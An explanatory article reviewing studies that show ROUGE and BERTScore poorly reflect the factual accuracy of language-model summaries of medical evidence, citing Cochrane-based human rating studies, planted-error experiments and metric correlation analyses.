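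A summary can reverse a finding without using any different words. One model's summary of a trial in patients with new hips or knees included the finding that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing blood clots. Swapping the two drug names makes the finding false, but ROUGE-1 stays the same because the text still has the same words, and ROUGE-L falls by about 0.03 in a 75-word text. The trial's abstract reported a "significantly higher rate" of clots with aspirin, so a correct summary can replace "higher" with "more effective" and switch the order of the drugs, but it would lose more points than the false version.

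### Too much or too little certainty

A summary can overstate the evidence just by dropping a "probably", and an equally small change can understate it, which can be just as dangerous. Tang and colleagues describe a review of a procedure that opens narrowed arteries inside the skull. The review found moderate-certainty evidence that adding the procedure to drug treatment raises the short-term risk of stroke and death. A generated summary presented this finding with low confidence, which plays down a serious harm. The 2026 analysis of AI agents also found errors in both directions, including high- or moderate-certainty findings described as "low" or "very low".

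Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether models reach the right level of certainty. They turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions and gave 24 models the relevant studies. For each question, a model had to choose whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there were too few data. The strongest model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62% correctly. Accuracy was higher when the reviewers had graded the evidence as more certain, and Polzak and colleagues concluded that all the models lacked scepticism towards weak evidence. Newer models may well score higher, but the design is still useful because it scores "uncertain effect" and "lower" as different answers, even though the two conclusions might differ by a single "may" in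 a written summary.

### Fabrication and omission

Xie and colleagues divide factual errors into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. Reversed effects are intrinsic and invented outcomes are extrinsic. Omissions fit neither category because there is no statement to check.

Omitting content can lower a summary's ROUGE recall, but adding invented content does not. If a team reports only recall, a summary with three invented outcomes can score the same as an otherwise identical summary with none. Invented text can even raise recall if it uses words from the reference that the rest of the summary lacks.

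Overlap scores detect omissions better than other errors, as the 0.85 in the table suggests. But a summary of the steroid review loses recall whether it leaves out the effect on infant deaths or the request for more trial data.

### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Some errors of certainty and omission come together. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for conclusions that were broader than those of the original text. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

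- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a conclusion like this. When asked simply for a summary, DeepSeek wrote such a conclusion for 46 of the abstracts, ChatGPT-4o for 65 and LLaMA 3.3 for 89. Anthropic's Claude models did so for between 19 and 40. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies mostly raised the number. DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

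For 100 full-length medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by several GPT models and DeepSeek with summaries that specialists wrote for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. In the original abstract, two weekly doses were superior to placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the result for body mass index, and adds the word "safe".

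Scored against the original sentence, LLaMA's version has a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.26. The recall is low mostly because the summary has only 18 words and the original has 43. Even if all 18 words came from the original, recall would be only 0.42. A change of tense lowers the scores even less, because it usually affects a single word, and often has no effect if the program uses stemming.

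The percentages need careful interpretation because Peters and Chin-Yee coded the form of a conclusion without assessing whether the evidence justified it. They acknowledge that some generalisations are warranted, and systematic reviews exist to generalise across trials. Cochrane's standard sentence for high-certainty evidence uses the present tense, so this test would count many expert conclusions as generalised. The rates are therefore of little use for judging evidence summaries, but the missing doses, durations and comparisons would be faults in any summary.

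### Similar scores, different ratings

Tang and colleagues were among the first to compare similarity scores with expert ratings of summaries by large language models. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, which are now several generations old, so the study is now more useful as a test of the metrics than as a measure of what models can do.

The study used 53 recent Cochrane reviews from six clinical areas: Alzheimer's disease, kidney disease, oesophageal cancer, neurological conditions, skin disorders and heart failure. The models had to summarise each review in four sentences, and the Authors' conclusions section served as the reference. ChatGPT received the whole abstract without its conclusions in one set-up and only the objectives and main results in another. GPT-3.5 received only the objectives and main results.

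All three set-ups had similar scores on ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU. The scores were low, and Tang and colleagues plot them on an axis that ends at 0.3. They would have given a researcher little reason to prefer one set-up over another.

Six specialists, one for each clinical area, then rated the summaries on a five-point scale without a fixed order of presentation. They found clear differences:

| Aspect | What the specialists found |
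|---|---|
| Factual consistency | ChatGPT with the main results had errors in fewer than 10% of summaries, significantly fewer than the other two set-ups |
| Completeness | Both ChatGPT set-ups gave complete summaries more than 75% of the time; GPT-3.5 was noticeably worse |
| Potential harm | ChatGPT with the main results had the fewest harmful summaries, under 10% |
| Coherence | Most summaries were coherent, with ChatGPT ahead of GPT-3.5 |

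The comparison between the two ChatGPT set-ups is the most informative because both used the same model and instructions. Giving ChatGPT the whole abstract made its summaries less complete and less accurate. Tang and colleagues suggest that the longer text made it focus less on the important results. The summaries still used the topic's usual vocabulary, which is most of what overlap scores measure.

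The specialists could also pick the summaries they liked most and least. They picked ChatGPT given the main results as a favourite about half the time, compared with 26% for ChatGPT given the whole abstract and 21% for GPT-3.5. They disliked summaries mainly for missing information, fabrication and misinterpretation.

The specialists traced potential harm to misinterpretation, fabrication and missing information, but never to an attribute error. For example, one summary reported four trials when there were only two, and the specialists did not think this could hurt a patient. ROUGE penalizes that mistake as much as calling a useless drug effective. An ideal metric would weight the two errors very differently, but neither ROUGE nor BERTScore can do this.

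The study had only one rater for each clinical area, so its results cannot distinguish a strict rater from a difficult topic. The models also worked from an abstract in which the reviewers had already combined the trials, which is much easier than combining them from scratch. Three set-ups are too few to show how well a metric ranks systems; Wang and colleagues used six to study that question.

### Planting errors on purpose

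Comparing summaries from different systems doesn't fully show what caused a score, because two summaries usually differ in many ways at once. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by introducing errors into correct texts. Both use clinical documents rather than evidence summaries.

In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, in 40 doctors' notes of the kind that AI now drafts from recorded consultations. They scored each damaged note against its original with ROUGE, BERTScore and a measure of shared medical terms. No score changed by more than 0.037. A small change is expected when a long note contains one defect and is otherwise identical to the original. But these conditions were ideal for the metrics, because in normal use the two texts would be written separately, and a drop of 0.037 would be hard to distinguish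 from the effect of ordinary differences in wording.

*Beyond Fluency* (2026) tests edits to reports on MRI scans of the spine, and includes harmless edits for comparison. These are the falls in BERTScore:

| Edit | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Superficial change of structure | 11.5% |
| Paraphrase | 6.6% |
| Reversed negation | 6.6% |
| Exchanged medical terms | 5.5% |
| Swapped anatomical location | 5.3% |

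Changing whether a patient has a condition lowered the BERTScore exactly as much as rewording the report did, and putting the finding in the wrong part of the spine lowered it less. The size of each drop depends partly on how much text the edit changed, so the table does not show that BERTScore penalizes a paraphrase more per word than a wrong location. But a doctor choosing between the two reports by their scores would still pick the one with the wrong location over the correct paraphrase.

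### Summaries of reversed evidence

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) reports the most direct test on evidence summaries. Its benchmark has 81 meta-analyses, which cover 2,250 studies and come from 24 medical specialties. A model must write the conclusion of each meta-analysis from its title and the abstracts of its studies.

One condition used the real abstracts, and another used versions that a language model had rewritten to negate their claims. The model was instructed to keep the study design and methods, change only the findings, and make the opposite result medically plausible. A model that faithfully summarised the rewritten abstracts would therefore produce a fluent conclusion about the right patients and treatment but report the wrong result.

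Ha and colleagues scored the output with BERTScore and with a panel of three language-model judges, which rated it from 0 to 5. They had checked the judges against raters with medical or biological training.

| Model | Judges, true abstracts | Judges, negated abstracts | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 3.16 | 1.01 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
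| o4-mini | 2.79 | 1.19 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 27B | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.72 | 1.03 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 2.55 | 1.17 | 0.840 | 0.842 |

Negating the evidence lowered the judges' score for Gemini Flash 2.5 by more than two points, but lowered its BERTScore by only 0.010, which is less than the standard error. Gemini was the only model whose BERTScore fell. Gemma's stayed the same, and the other five models' scores rose slightly. Those increases are too small to mean anything, but a useful metric should have shown a large drop for every model.

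The judges' prompt contained only the generated conclusion and the original one, the same two texts that BERTScore compares. The reference therefore contained enough information to identify the false conclusions, but BERTScore lost that information when it averaged over the tokens.

BERTScore was almost as insensitive to missing evidence. When Gemma was given only the title and no abstracts, its BERTScore was 0.845, slightly above its 0.840 with the true abstracts. The judges rated its summaries 1.77 without abstracts and 2.58 with them.

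The judges gave the negated condition an average score of about 1, the score for a substantially different text, even though a score of 0 was meant for contradictory conclusions. Many of the rewritten abstracts may have reported no effect instead of the opposite effect, or the judges may have been reluctant to give the lowest score. Either way, the gap between the two conditions is large.

Ha and colleagues also present the result as a serious weakness in the models, which turned false findings into confident conclusions without flagging any problem. That seems a little harsh, because the prompt for the final conclusion told the models to rely strictly on the material provided and add no outside knowledge. A model that rejected the abstracts would have violated that instruction. The experiment is better evidence about BERTScore than about the models' ability to recognise bad evidence.

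It is also an extreme case because every abstract was false. A typical error affects one finding among several and would presumably change BERTScore even less.

### References that go beyond the abstracts

To build the benchmark, Ha and colleagues needed meta-analyses whose conclusions a reader could work out from the studies' abstracts. They gave Gemini Flash 2.5 each published conclusion along with those abstracts, and asked it three times to rate from 0 to 5 how well the abstracts supported the conclusion. They kept only the papers with an average rating above 4, which were 187 of the 1,463 candidates (13%). The final 81 are a sample of these, balanced by publication year.

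The threshold was strict enough to reject conclusions that scored a 4, or "good sufficiency", so some of the rejected conclusions probably had most of their support in the abstracts. The filter also relied on one model, which then ranked first in the benchmark. Ha and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias but argue that the results hold across different families of models. Even if the true share of supported conclusions were two or three times as high, most conclusions would still contain something important that the abstracts lack.

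The Cochrane and MS^2 datasets also give systems only abstracts and score them against the reviewers' text. If their reviews are similar, the references contain a lot that no system could have learned from its input, such as a judgement about the quality of the trials, a result from the full papers or a recommendation based on clinical experience. A model that keeps strictly to the evidence it was given loses points for leaving these out.

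The specialists in the study by Tang and colleagues rated the human conclusions as well as the generated ones. They marked 28% of the human conclusions as containing fabrications, but found no fabricated statements from ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues warn against taking the 28% at face value, because the specialists checked everything against the abstract alone, and the full review might support a statement that its abstract does not. Tang and colleagues therefore left the human conclusions out of their comparison charts. The specialists still chose the human text as a favourite 34% of the time, more often than two of the three generated versions, possibly because it offered an interpretation of the evidence.

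References can also be wrong. When clinicians checked the 40 expert notes that Gupta and colleagues used, they found unsupported statements in 32 of them and omissions in all 40. In one case, the patient had come in with pain in the right arm, but the note described an examination of the left wrist. A generated note would have scored lower for naming the correct side.

In the reference for the review of narrowed arteries, one of the phrases that the specialists flagged described the patients' condition as "severe", which the abstract does not mention. Tang and colleagues later found support for it in the results section of the full review. A model that had seen only the abstract would have had no basis for writing "severe", but ROUGE would have given it credit for guessing a word that appears in the reference.

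## How the scores compare with human judgement

Even a metric that overlooks single-word errors could be useful if its scores broadly agreed with expert opinion. Researchers test this by asking people to rate generated summaries and correlating the ratings with the scores. Two groups have done this for Cochrane reviews, one in 2020 and one in 2023. Both found that ROUGE was a poor indicator of accuracy, but some of their results are much better supported than others.

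### Five systems with nearly the same ROUGE score

Wallace and colleagues trained five variants of BART, a language model that turns one text into another, to write Cochrane conclusions from trial abstracts. They paid a doctor to rate each variant's summaries of the same 100 reviews. The doctor saw the summaries in random order, without knowing which variant had produced each one. The doctor judged relevance and fluency from the summary alone, then saw the Cochrane conclusion and rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary agreed with its findings. The last two columns count the summaries that scored above 3.

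| Variant | ROUGE-L, development set | ROUGE-L, test set | Fluent, of 100 | Factually acceptable, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.264 | 0.265 | 90 | 40 |
| Extra training on trial reports | 0.263 | 0.269 | 97 | 34 |
| Extra training, key elements marked | 0.268 | 0.266 | 96 | 54 |
| Extra training, large and reliable trials first | 0.267 | 0.267 | 93 | 46 |
| Extra training, marked and sorted | 0.265 | 0.265 | 88 | 47 |

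Putting tags around the key elements of the abstracts (populations, treatments, outcomes and main findings) raised the average factual rating from 2.92 to 3.46, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.001). The tags barely changed ROUGE-L, which rose by 0.005 on one set of reviews and fell by 0.003 on the other, so a team that looked only at that score would have had little reason to keep them.

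The 100 reviews came from the development set, one of two random samples of about 450 reviews that Wallace and colleagues kept out of training. On that set, ROUGE-L ranks the five variants in almost the same order as the doctor's counts, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. On the test set, it ranks the variant with the fewest acceptable summaries first, and the correlation with the same counts is −0.41. The differences in ROUGE-L are too small to show reliably which variant is best, even when the order matches the doctor's counts.

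Wallace and colleagues also tested whether ROUGE-L predicted the factual ratings of the 500 individual summaries. Higher scores went with better ratings, but the association was too weak to distinguish from chance (p ≈ 0.18).

All of these counts depend on one person's standards. In a pilot, the hired doctor's factual ratings agreed reasonably well with those of a doctor on the research team (weighted kappa 0.535, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). On a later sample, kappa was only 0.04, and the team's doctor gave scores 1.62 points higher on average. The two doctors disagreed most often when the Cochrane conclusion said that reliable evidence was lacking but hinted at a benefit, and the generated summary mentioned only the lack of evidence. The range of 34 to 54 may therefore reflect too harsh a standard. The team's doctor also rated the tagged variant higher than the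 untagged one (3.70 against 3.35), but 20 reviews are too few to be conclusive.

### Rating 597 summaries

Wang and colleagues collected more ratings from more people and kept the facets of quality separate. They used six systems from the Cochrane half of the 2022 shared task, five of them entries and one the organisers' BART baseline. ITTC-1 and ITTC-2 are two settings of the same model, and the leaderboard lists BART-large as PuneICT.

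Two raters with undergraduate training in biomedicine did the main ratings. They covered about 100 summaries per system, half of them from 50 reviews that all six systems shared and half from other reviews picked at random. In total they rated 597 summaries from 274 reviews. For each one, they saw the generated summary beside the Cochrane conclusion and answered eight questions:

- Is the summary fluent?
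- Does its population match the reference? Its intervention? Its outcome?
- What effect direction does the reference report, and what does the summary report?
- How strong is the claim in the reference, and how strong is it in the summary?

Wang and colleagues turned the answers into four scores between 0 and 1. The PIO score averages the three matches. The direction score is 1 if the two texts report the same direction and 0 if they don't. The strength score measures how close the two claims are.

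Five people familiar with biomedical language processing, one of whom had biomedical training, compared pairs of summaries. They chose which of the two more accurately reflected the content of the reference, and could answer "neither". This produced 452 choices.

Wang and colleagues first ranked the systems for each person by number of wins. They then combined these rankings with a Borda count, a voting method in which each person's top system gets five points, the next gets four, and so on down to zero, and the system with the most points comes first. They chose this method because it is likely to pick a system that would beat every other one head to head, if there is one.

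### Scores of single summaries

At the instance level, Wang and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between either metric and any of the four scores:

| Human score | Correlation with ROUGE | Correlation with BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −0.014 | 0.000 |
| PIO | −0.010 | 0.022 |
| Direction | 0.007 | 0.036 |
| Strength | −0.035 | −0.033 |

The largest of these correlations, 0.036, means that BERTScore accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in whether summaries got the direction right. Using either metric to filter out misleading summaries would work about as well as removing summaries at random.

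The near-zero correlations with PIO and strength are less informative than they look, because noise in the human ratings could also have pulled them towards zero. Both raters scored 70 of the summaries, and on some questions they often disagreed. On whether the outcome matched, they chose the same answer only 36% of the time (kappa 0.24), and merging "yes" with "partially" raised agreement only to 44%. Kappa was 0.33 for population and 0.30 for the strength of the reference's claim.

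The raters agreed 90% of the time on both direction questions, with kappas of 0.85 for the reference and 0.78 for the summary, so noisy ratings don't explain why ROUGE and BERTScore failed to predict whether the two directions matched. Even the PIO ratings weren't pure noise, since a metric that compares PIO elements correlated with them at 0.36.

The sample is also large enough that a true correlation with direction much above 0.12 is unlikely. With 597 summaries, the sampling error is around ±0.08, or slightly more because many of the summaries concern the same reviews.

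A better objection is that all six systems were weak. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none came close to human accuracy, so the data include few very good summaries. ROUGE or BERTScore might be better at separating excellent summaries from poor ones. But the systems got the direction of the effect right in some summaries and wrong in others, and a metric that doesn't distinguish them misses an important difference.

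### Rankings of whole systems

The system-level results are more dramatic. These are the ranks, with 1 as the best:

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | BERTScore on the leaderboard | Human choice | Fluency | PIO | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
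| BART baseline | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The systems rank the same on strength as on direction. SciSpace came first on BERTScore and last in the human choices, while ITTC-1 came fifth on both metrics and first in the human choices. The Spearman correlation with human choice, calculated from these ranks, is 0.03 for ROUGE and −0.20 for BERTScore, and the correlation with the PIO ranks is −0.66 for ROUGE and −0.77 for BERTScore. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the metrics as uncorrelated, or even anti-correlated, with human judgement.

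All of the disagreement with human choice comes from two systems, SciSpace and ITTC-1. Both metrics rank the other four systems in the same order as people did.

The claim that BERTScore ranks systems backwards is fragile because it also depends on which reviews go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged the metrics only over the reviews that people had rated, so that a system wouldn't gain or lose from an unusual sample. The leaderboard averaged over all 470 test reviews, and its BERTScore ranks have a correlation of 0.77 with human choice, instead of −0.20. ROUGE does not improve in the same way, as the leaderboard's ROUGE-L ranks give −0.26.

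Human choice is an imperfect standard too. Its correlation with the direction ranks is 0.03, the same as ROUGE's correlation with human choice. ITTC-2 came second in the choices even though it was the worst at matching the direction of the effect, so a metric could match people's choices well and still miss reversed findings. Wang and colleagues suggest that faults in fluency and PIO may be easier to notice, or more common. The five people also seem to have valued different things. One person's ranking resembled those for fluency and PIO, two people's resembled those for PIO and direction, and the other two had little in common with the rankings for most facets.

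### Stock phrases

Some of the systems' errors probably come from reusing long phrases across summaries, which neither metric penalizes. Wang and colleagues found that, for some systems, over 80% of summaries contained a ten-word sequence that also appeared in another of the same system's summaries. Human authors almost never repeat a sequence that long from one conclusion to another.

The repeated phrases came from the training data. Up to 90% of them also appeared in the conclusions the systems had trained on, and almost none appeared in the abstracts they were supposed to summarise. The systems also used them far more often than the experts had, by a factor of up to 500.

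These phrases frequently state a finding. For four of the six systems, the most common eight-word sequence was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", and the other two had close variants. The table shows how often each system used its favourite:

| System | Summaries with its most common eight-word phrase | Rank for direction | Rank on ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED-base-16k | 9% | 1 | 4 |
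| ITTC-1 | 19% | 3 | 5 |
| BART-large | 23% | 2 | 3 |
| SciSpace | 56% | 4 | 2 |
| BART baseline | 59% | 5 | 6 |
| ITTC-2 | 65% | 6 | 1 |

In the expert-written conclusions, the most common eight-word phrase appeared only 1.5% of the time. Systems that repeated themselves less tended to do better on direction, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. This is only suggestive, because it covers six systems and is one of many comparisons the data allow. But there is an obvious mechanism, since a system that reports insufficient evidence in two thirds of its summaries will get the direction wrong in any of those where the reviewers found a clear effect.

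ITTC-2 repeated itself most and still had the best ROUGE score. Stock phrases tend to score well on word overlap because they use words that often appear in conclusions. If the reference says "there is good evidence to support the use" of a drug, the phrase about insufficient evidence matches seven of those eight words. Checking one summary at a time also hides the problem, since each may look reasonable until a reader notices that most of the others say the same thing.

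The systems were less consistent in how much they copied from the abstracts. Depending on the system, 15% to 48% of summaries shared more wording with one of the input abstracts than with the reference summary. The share was highest for SciSpace, which extracts important sentences before summarising them.

### What six systems can show

Six systems can be ordered in 720 ways, and many of those orderings produce large correlations by chance. A Spearman correlation over six systems must be at least 0.886 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Neither metric's correlation with human choice or with the PIO ranks reaches this threshold, including the −0.77 between BERTScore and PIO and the 0.77 from the leaderboard's ranks. The leaderboard's BERTScore ranks just reach it with fluency, at 0.886, but with this many comparisons one such result could easily be chance.

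Adding more metrics of the same kind doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues computed seven metrics, and six of them ranked the systems similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.77 between every pair. If one of the six ranks the systems differently from people, the others probably will too. *Assessing Inter-metric Correlation for Multi-document Summarization Evaluation* (Ridenour, Agrawal and Olabisi, 2022) found that metrics that use a reference also correlated positively with one another on summaries of news, peer reviews and tweets. The study collected no human ratings, so it can't show whether the metrics match human judgement.

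The human ranking is uncertain as well. Wang and colleagues resampled each person's choices 10,000 times and recalculated the ranking. On average, the new rankings had a correlation of 0.716 with the original. Swapping the first and third systems, and also the last two, would give about the same correlation. With 452 choices spread over 15 possible pairs of systems, each pair got only about 30 comparisons.

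Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied these problems on two larger sets of news summaries, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25. They used Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of systems. Without ties, it is

τ = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*)

where *P* is the number of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0 means that the metric is right about half of the pairs, which is no better than guessing.

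Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm, so it ordered roughly 73% and 87% of pairs the same way as human judges. But many of those pairs were easy to order because one system was much better than the other. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed 23 recent papers and found that new systems typically beat the previous best by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a 100-point scale. Among pairs within 0.5 points of each other, τ fell to 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. BERTScore did better, but its τ on SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

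The five BART variants from 2020 also had close scores, within 0.005 of one another on ROUGE-L, so it is unsurprising that their order changed between the two sets of reviews.

The choice of systems can therefore make a metric look good or bad. The Cochrane leaderboard also included LongT5-Pubmed, whose ROUGE-L of 0.090 was about half that of the others. People did not rate its summaries, presumably because Wang and colleagues excluded systems with disfluent output. If they had included it and everyone had ranked it last, the correlation with human choice would have risen from 0.03 to 0.39 for ROUGE and from −0.20 to 0.25 for BERTScore, even though neither metric would have been any better at comparing the six systems that people did rate.

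Deutsch and colleagues found moderate to strong correlations between metric rankings and human ones across all systems. Wang and colleagues cite them as having found minimal correlation, but that is true only of systems with similar scores. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that steady gains in ROUGE over several years probably reflect better summaries, even if many individual gains are not real.

Deutsch and colleagues' estimates are also uncertain. About 24 pairs on SummEval fell within 0.5 points, so a τ of 0.08 means that roughly 13 were ranked correctly and 11 incorrectly. With only the 100 rated articles, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's overall τ ran from −0.09 to 0.84. Scoring the systems on the full test set of 11,490 articles narrowed these intervals by about half on SummEval, so Deutsch and colleagues recommend using every available summary when computing the automatic scores.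 By that advice, the leaderboard's BERTScore ranks deserve at least as much weight as those from the 2023 sample.

The near-zero correlations for single summaries are much stronger evidence than the rankings because they are based on hundreds of summaries rather than six averages. The most important correlation, the one for direction, is also based on ratings that people made consistently.

### News, patents and government reports

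ROUGE does better on news, where a summary mostly selects facts instead of combining findings. The broadest recent comparison is by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*. They tested 14 automatic metrics against human ratings on seven datasets, with over 1,500 rated summaries. These are the correlations with ratings of factual accuracy, again as Kendall's τ:

| Dataset | Type of text | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
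|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | News | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| QAGS-XSUM | News | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Arxiv | Scientific papers | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GovReport | Government reports | −0.06 | −0.46 |
| TLDR | Reddit posts | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| PatentSumEval | Patents | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, most of ROUGE's correlations with human judgement are weakly or moderately positive. Their summary, which describes the correlations for word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU as weak or negative, is therefore too pessimistic about ROUGE. The clearest negative correlations are −0.61 for BLEU on the accuracy of summaries of scientific papers and −0.46 for BERTScore on government reports.

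The differences between datasets are more informative than any average. Even within news, ROUGE-L's τ ranges from −0.02 to 0.55. On government reports, ROUGE-L has no relation to accuracy, but its τ with coverage (how much of the important content a summary includes) is 0.55. BERTScore's τ with coverage on the same reports is −0.46. Good results on one kind of text are therefore weak evidence that a metric will work on another. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing a metric on ratings from one's own field before using it.

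The high correlations for patents call for caution because they are not statistically significant. Correlations as low as 0.05 on the Reddit posts are significant, which suggests that the patent figures compare only a handful of systems. Nguyen and colleagues argue that word overlap suits patents because a synonym can change a claim's legal meaning. They also found that three of the patent systems copied long passages word for word, which gave them high ROUGE scores but low ratings for clarity.

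None of the seven datasets consists of medical evidence summaries. Nguyen and colleagues also describe their evaluation as reference-free, which implies that they used ROUGE to compare each summary with its source. Text copied from a source scores well on ROUGE and is usually accurate about that source. This gives ROUGE an advantage here that it lacks when studies conflict and have to be weighed against each other.

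### Newer models and related tasks

Wang and colleagues studied systems that are much older than today's models and were all trained specifically on Cochrane reviews. Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a general-purpose model, GPT-3, in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*. GPT-3 is also old now, but it made a different kind of mistake.

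One study tested GPT-3 on 50 Cochrane reviews. The abstracts for many of the reviews were too long for GPT-3 to read together, so it summarised each abstract and then drew a conclusion about the evidence from those summaries. Three people with medical training rated every result. They judged that the summaries supported most of the conclusions, but that more than half of the conclusions differed from those of the Cochrane reviewers. GPT-3 reported a benefit from the treatment in most cases, while the reviewers were more cautious.

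GPT-3's conclusions scored 0.27 on ROUGE-1, 0.06 on ROUGE-2 and 0.16 on ROUGE-L. In Lyu and Ke's collection, notes that different researchers wrote about the same paper also averaged 0.27 on ROUGE-1 when compared with each other. The comparison is inexact because the texts differ in length and type, but it shows that texts can score as high as two experts' notes typically do and still often disagree about whether treatments work. Shaib and colleagues put the ROUGE scores in an appendix and call them rather unreliable for judging models like GPT-3. They did not correlate the scores with their own ratings.

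A summary can closely match the wording of its source and still misreport the finding, as one example from Shaib and colleagues shows. An abstract reported that giving betamethasone, a corticosteroid, to pregnant women led to three reductions, including a 19% reduction in the variation in the baby's heart rate. GPT-3 reused the sentence with all three percentages but attributed them to dexamethasone, a different corticosteroid, and described the effect as beneficial. The two sentences score 57 out of 100 on BLEU, and Shaib and colleagues treat anything above 30 as highly similar.

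For more recent models, most of the evidence comes from related tasks. *MedMeta*, in which Ha and colleagues reversed the evidence, is an exception, but it tested BERTScore on deliberately false input rather than on ordinary mistakes. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), people chose between DeepSeek-V3.1's and Llama-3.3-70B's summaries of retrieved research papers. ROUGE's agreement with their choices was between 0.03 and 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was a hard test for ROUGE because the reference contained only the papers' titles.

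*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares metrics with expert scores for models' explanations of medical answers. ROUGE-L, BERTScore and three similar metrics had correlations with the expert scores of between −0.17 and 0.45. Language-model judges with access to a reference reached 0.68 to 0.87 on the same scores, so noise in the experts' ratings can't be the main reason the similarity metrics did badly. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that no metric aligned closely with human judgement of diagnoses written by ChatGPT, and that the best one used a database of medical terms.

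*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) suggests one reason for these weak correlations. It separates the facts in doctors' reference summaries of hospital stays into those with identifiable support in the model's input and those without, which were the majority. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with how well the output reproduced the unsupported facts but only 0.10 for the supported ones. For a medical model, the figures were 0.42 and 0.21. Reproduction of the facts was itself scored automatically, not rated by people, but the correlations indicate that a model can raise its ROUGE score more by guessing what the doctor would add than by reporting what the records contain.

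Cochrane conclusions raise the same problem, and more references would only partly solve it. *References Matter* (2025) cites earlier work in which extra references made metrics correlate better with human judgement. For Cochrane reviews, that would mean paying several teams to write conclusions about the same trials, and the metric still wouldn't account for which parts of those conclusions a model could have learned from its input.

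## Measuring readability and quality of language

A summary can report the evidence correctly but still be hard for its readers to understand. The grading instructions in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) define fluency as the quality of single sentences, such as their grammar and punctuation, and coherence as how well the sentences build on one another. Readability also depends on the audience. The sentence "Antenatal corticosteroids reduce perinatal mortality" is fluent and easy for an obstetrician to read, but many pregnant women would need it in plainer words.

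Fluency is the least urgent of these problems. In 2020, the doctor who rated summaries for Wallace and colleagues already found most of them fluent, but far fewer factually acceptable. Current models rarely make grammatical errors, but they still write sentences that a patient can't follow.

### Scrambled words with a perfect score

*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* points out that ROUGE-1 is the simplest metric in its family because it ignores word order. Scrambling the reference "metformin reduced blood glucose in women with gestational diabetes" into "diabetes women reduced with glucose gestational metformin in blood" leaves ROUGE-1 at a perfect 1, but lowers ROUGE-2 to 0 and ROUGE-L to 0.33. The scrambled version still scores at least as well on all three metrics as the grammatical, true paraphrase of the reference, which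 scored only 0.27, 0 and 0.09.

ROUGE penalizes incoherence even less. Shuffling a summary's sentences leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged and affects ROUGE-2 only through the word pairs that span two sentences. In a 75-word summary with four sentences, at most three of the 74 word pairs change, so ROUGE-2 against the unshuffled version stays at 0.96 or above.

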